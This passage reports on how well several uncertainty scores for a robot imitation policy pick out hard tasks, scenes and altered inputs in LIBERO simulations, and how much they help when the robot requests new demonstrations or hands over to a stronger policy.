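The last row of the table ranks tasks by how many demonstrations the policy has of each, without modelling uncertainty. This ranking matched or beat every learned score. At the start, the policy failed almost every time on the seven tasks without demonstrations and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts on the other three, so any score that separated those three from the rest would have looked impressive.

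Correlation with task success can be a misleading test of whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of one policy's sampled actions does not measure it, but before the new demonstrations this entropy had a correlation of 0.72 with task success, because the actions happened to spread more widely on the tasks without demonstrations. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation was 0.15.

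This result also affects how to interpret the correlations that Römer and colleagues reported, since their test has the same design. VFD may outperform the other scores mainly because it is better at recognising which tasks the demonstrations cover. That ability is still useful, because a robot in a new kitchen has no record of how many demonstrations match the scene in front of it. However, VFD's lead does not show that it can find the difficult starting positions within a familiar task.

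### Differences within a task

To test whether the scores could choose which scenes to hand over, Keller and colleagues ranked the 50 starting scenes of each task separately. None of them did this well. The best result after ten rounds was 0.11, for the action head, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.20.

Much of the difficulty came from chance. The researchers ran each policy three times from every scene and split the variance in success into three parts.

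| Source of variation in success | Before new demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Repeatable differences between scenes of a task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
| Differences between attempts from the same scene | about 20% | 44% |

A score computed from the starting image cannot predict the variation in the last row. Three attempts also give a poor estimate of how hard a scene is. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, all three attempts will have the same result one time in four. The perfect choice with hindsight is based partly on such luck, so no score could be expected to reach 1.

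For comparison, Keller and colleagues ranked the scenes by how much the stronger policy had gained in one attempt and tested that ranking on the other two, where it scored 0.27. LIBERO's standard scenes are therefore too similar, and their outcomes too random, for the low results to show whether the uncertainty scores contain useful information about individual scenes. The context head and VFD also largely disagreed about which scenes were most uncertain, with a rank correlation of only about 0.26 within tasks, and this experiment cannot show which was right.

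### Repeating SAVE at lower cost

Keller and colleagues also ran SAVE with each score. Each run requested 75 demonstrations over 15 rounds, and the heads incorporated the new demonstrations after every round.

| How the robot chose | Final success | New demonstrations from 75 requests | Extra computing per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.7% | 46 | – |
| VFD | 61.9% | 69 | 44 minutes |
| Gaussian fit | 64.4% | 63 | 45 minutes |
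| Context head | 65.7% | 75 | 1 minute |
| Action head | 61.8% | 75 | 12 minutes |

Every uncertainty score did better than random choice, but three runs are too few to rank the scores. VFD's result was lower than the 67.1% that Römer and colleagues reported, while random choice and the Gaussian fit came close to their earlier results.

The third column shows that random choice wasted 29 of its 75 requests on demonstrations the robot already had, which the program allowed. The heads never requested a repeat, because the variance drops almost to zero at a stored demonstration. Part of their advantage over random choice may therefore come from avoiding repeats rather than from choosing better demonstrations. Keller and colleagues kept the rule allowing repeats from the original program, so the same doubt applies to SAVE's advantage in the earlier LIBERO simulations. The problem would not arise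 if a person recorded a new demonstration for every request.

The reduction in computing time is clearer. Over the 15 rounds, the context head took about 15 minutes of processor time and VFD took about 15 hours, including the initial training of the second policy. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes with the context head, 8.9 with the action head and 38.8 with VFD. The heads slow down as the number of stored observations grows, and Keller and colleagues did not test them with more than about 10,000.

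### Changing one input at a time

Because the standard scenes differed so little, the researchers trained new policies on all ten tasks and then created larger differences within each task by altering the lighting, the camera position, the wording of the instruction, the objects or the robot's own state. They measured detection by how often an altered starting observation scored higher than an unaltered one from the same task, where guessing would give 0.5. The action head averaged 0.86, the context head 0.81 and VFD 0.80.

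They also attached a separate head to each input's features before the network combined them. When the wrist camera went black, the wrist-camera head detected this every time, and the other three heads scored 0.5. When the robot's reported hand position was off by 3 cm, the robot-state head detected every case, while the context head missed the error completely and VFD scored 0.62.

Such heads could help a robot make a more specific request, such as asking someone to check a camera or rephrase an instruction, though Keller and colleagues did not test this use. The separate heads missed mismatches between inputs that were each familiar. When the instruction came from another known task whose objects were missing from the scene, all the separate heads stayed at 0.5. The action head, which takes the combined features as input, detected every mismatch.

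For a second referral test, the researchers trained the stronger policy on altered versions of the same demonstrations. Both policies succeeded in 79% of attempts on unaltered scenes. On altered scenes, the stronger policy succeeded in 71% and the robot's own policy in 58%. Referral within tasks worked much better than in the first test, with scores of 0.46 for the action head and 0.40 for both the context head and VFD. The action head's lead of 0.06 over VFD had a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.10.

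These conditions favoured referral, because the stronger policy had trained on the kinds of alteration used in the test. The study used one policy in simulation, with no human helpers. None of the alterations changed how much the demonstrators disagreed, so the test shows that the scores respond to unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show whether VFD ignores aleatoric uncertainty.

### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

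An unfamiliar input leads to failure only if it affects what the robot should do or how well its policy can do it. Mild noise in the camera images raised the wrist-camera head's score but did not lower the success rate. Across all the alterations, those that were easier to detect tended to do more harm, with a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Of the alterations that the action head detected almost perfectly, some lowered success by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. Some changes to the scene that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points.

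Handing over to a stronger policy may not help, even when an unfamiliar input causes the failure. When the wrist camera was blacked out, the robot's own policy always failed and the stronger policy succeeded half the time, so handing over was worthwhile. Moving the main camera worsened both policies' performance about equally. When something partly hid the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the robot's own.

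A familiar input does not guarantee success either. The variance at a stored demonstration is almost zero whether or not the policy has learned to do the task from there. If a robot has seen a microwave door a hundred times and still cannot open it, a kernel-variance head will give the scene a low uncertainty score.
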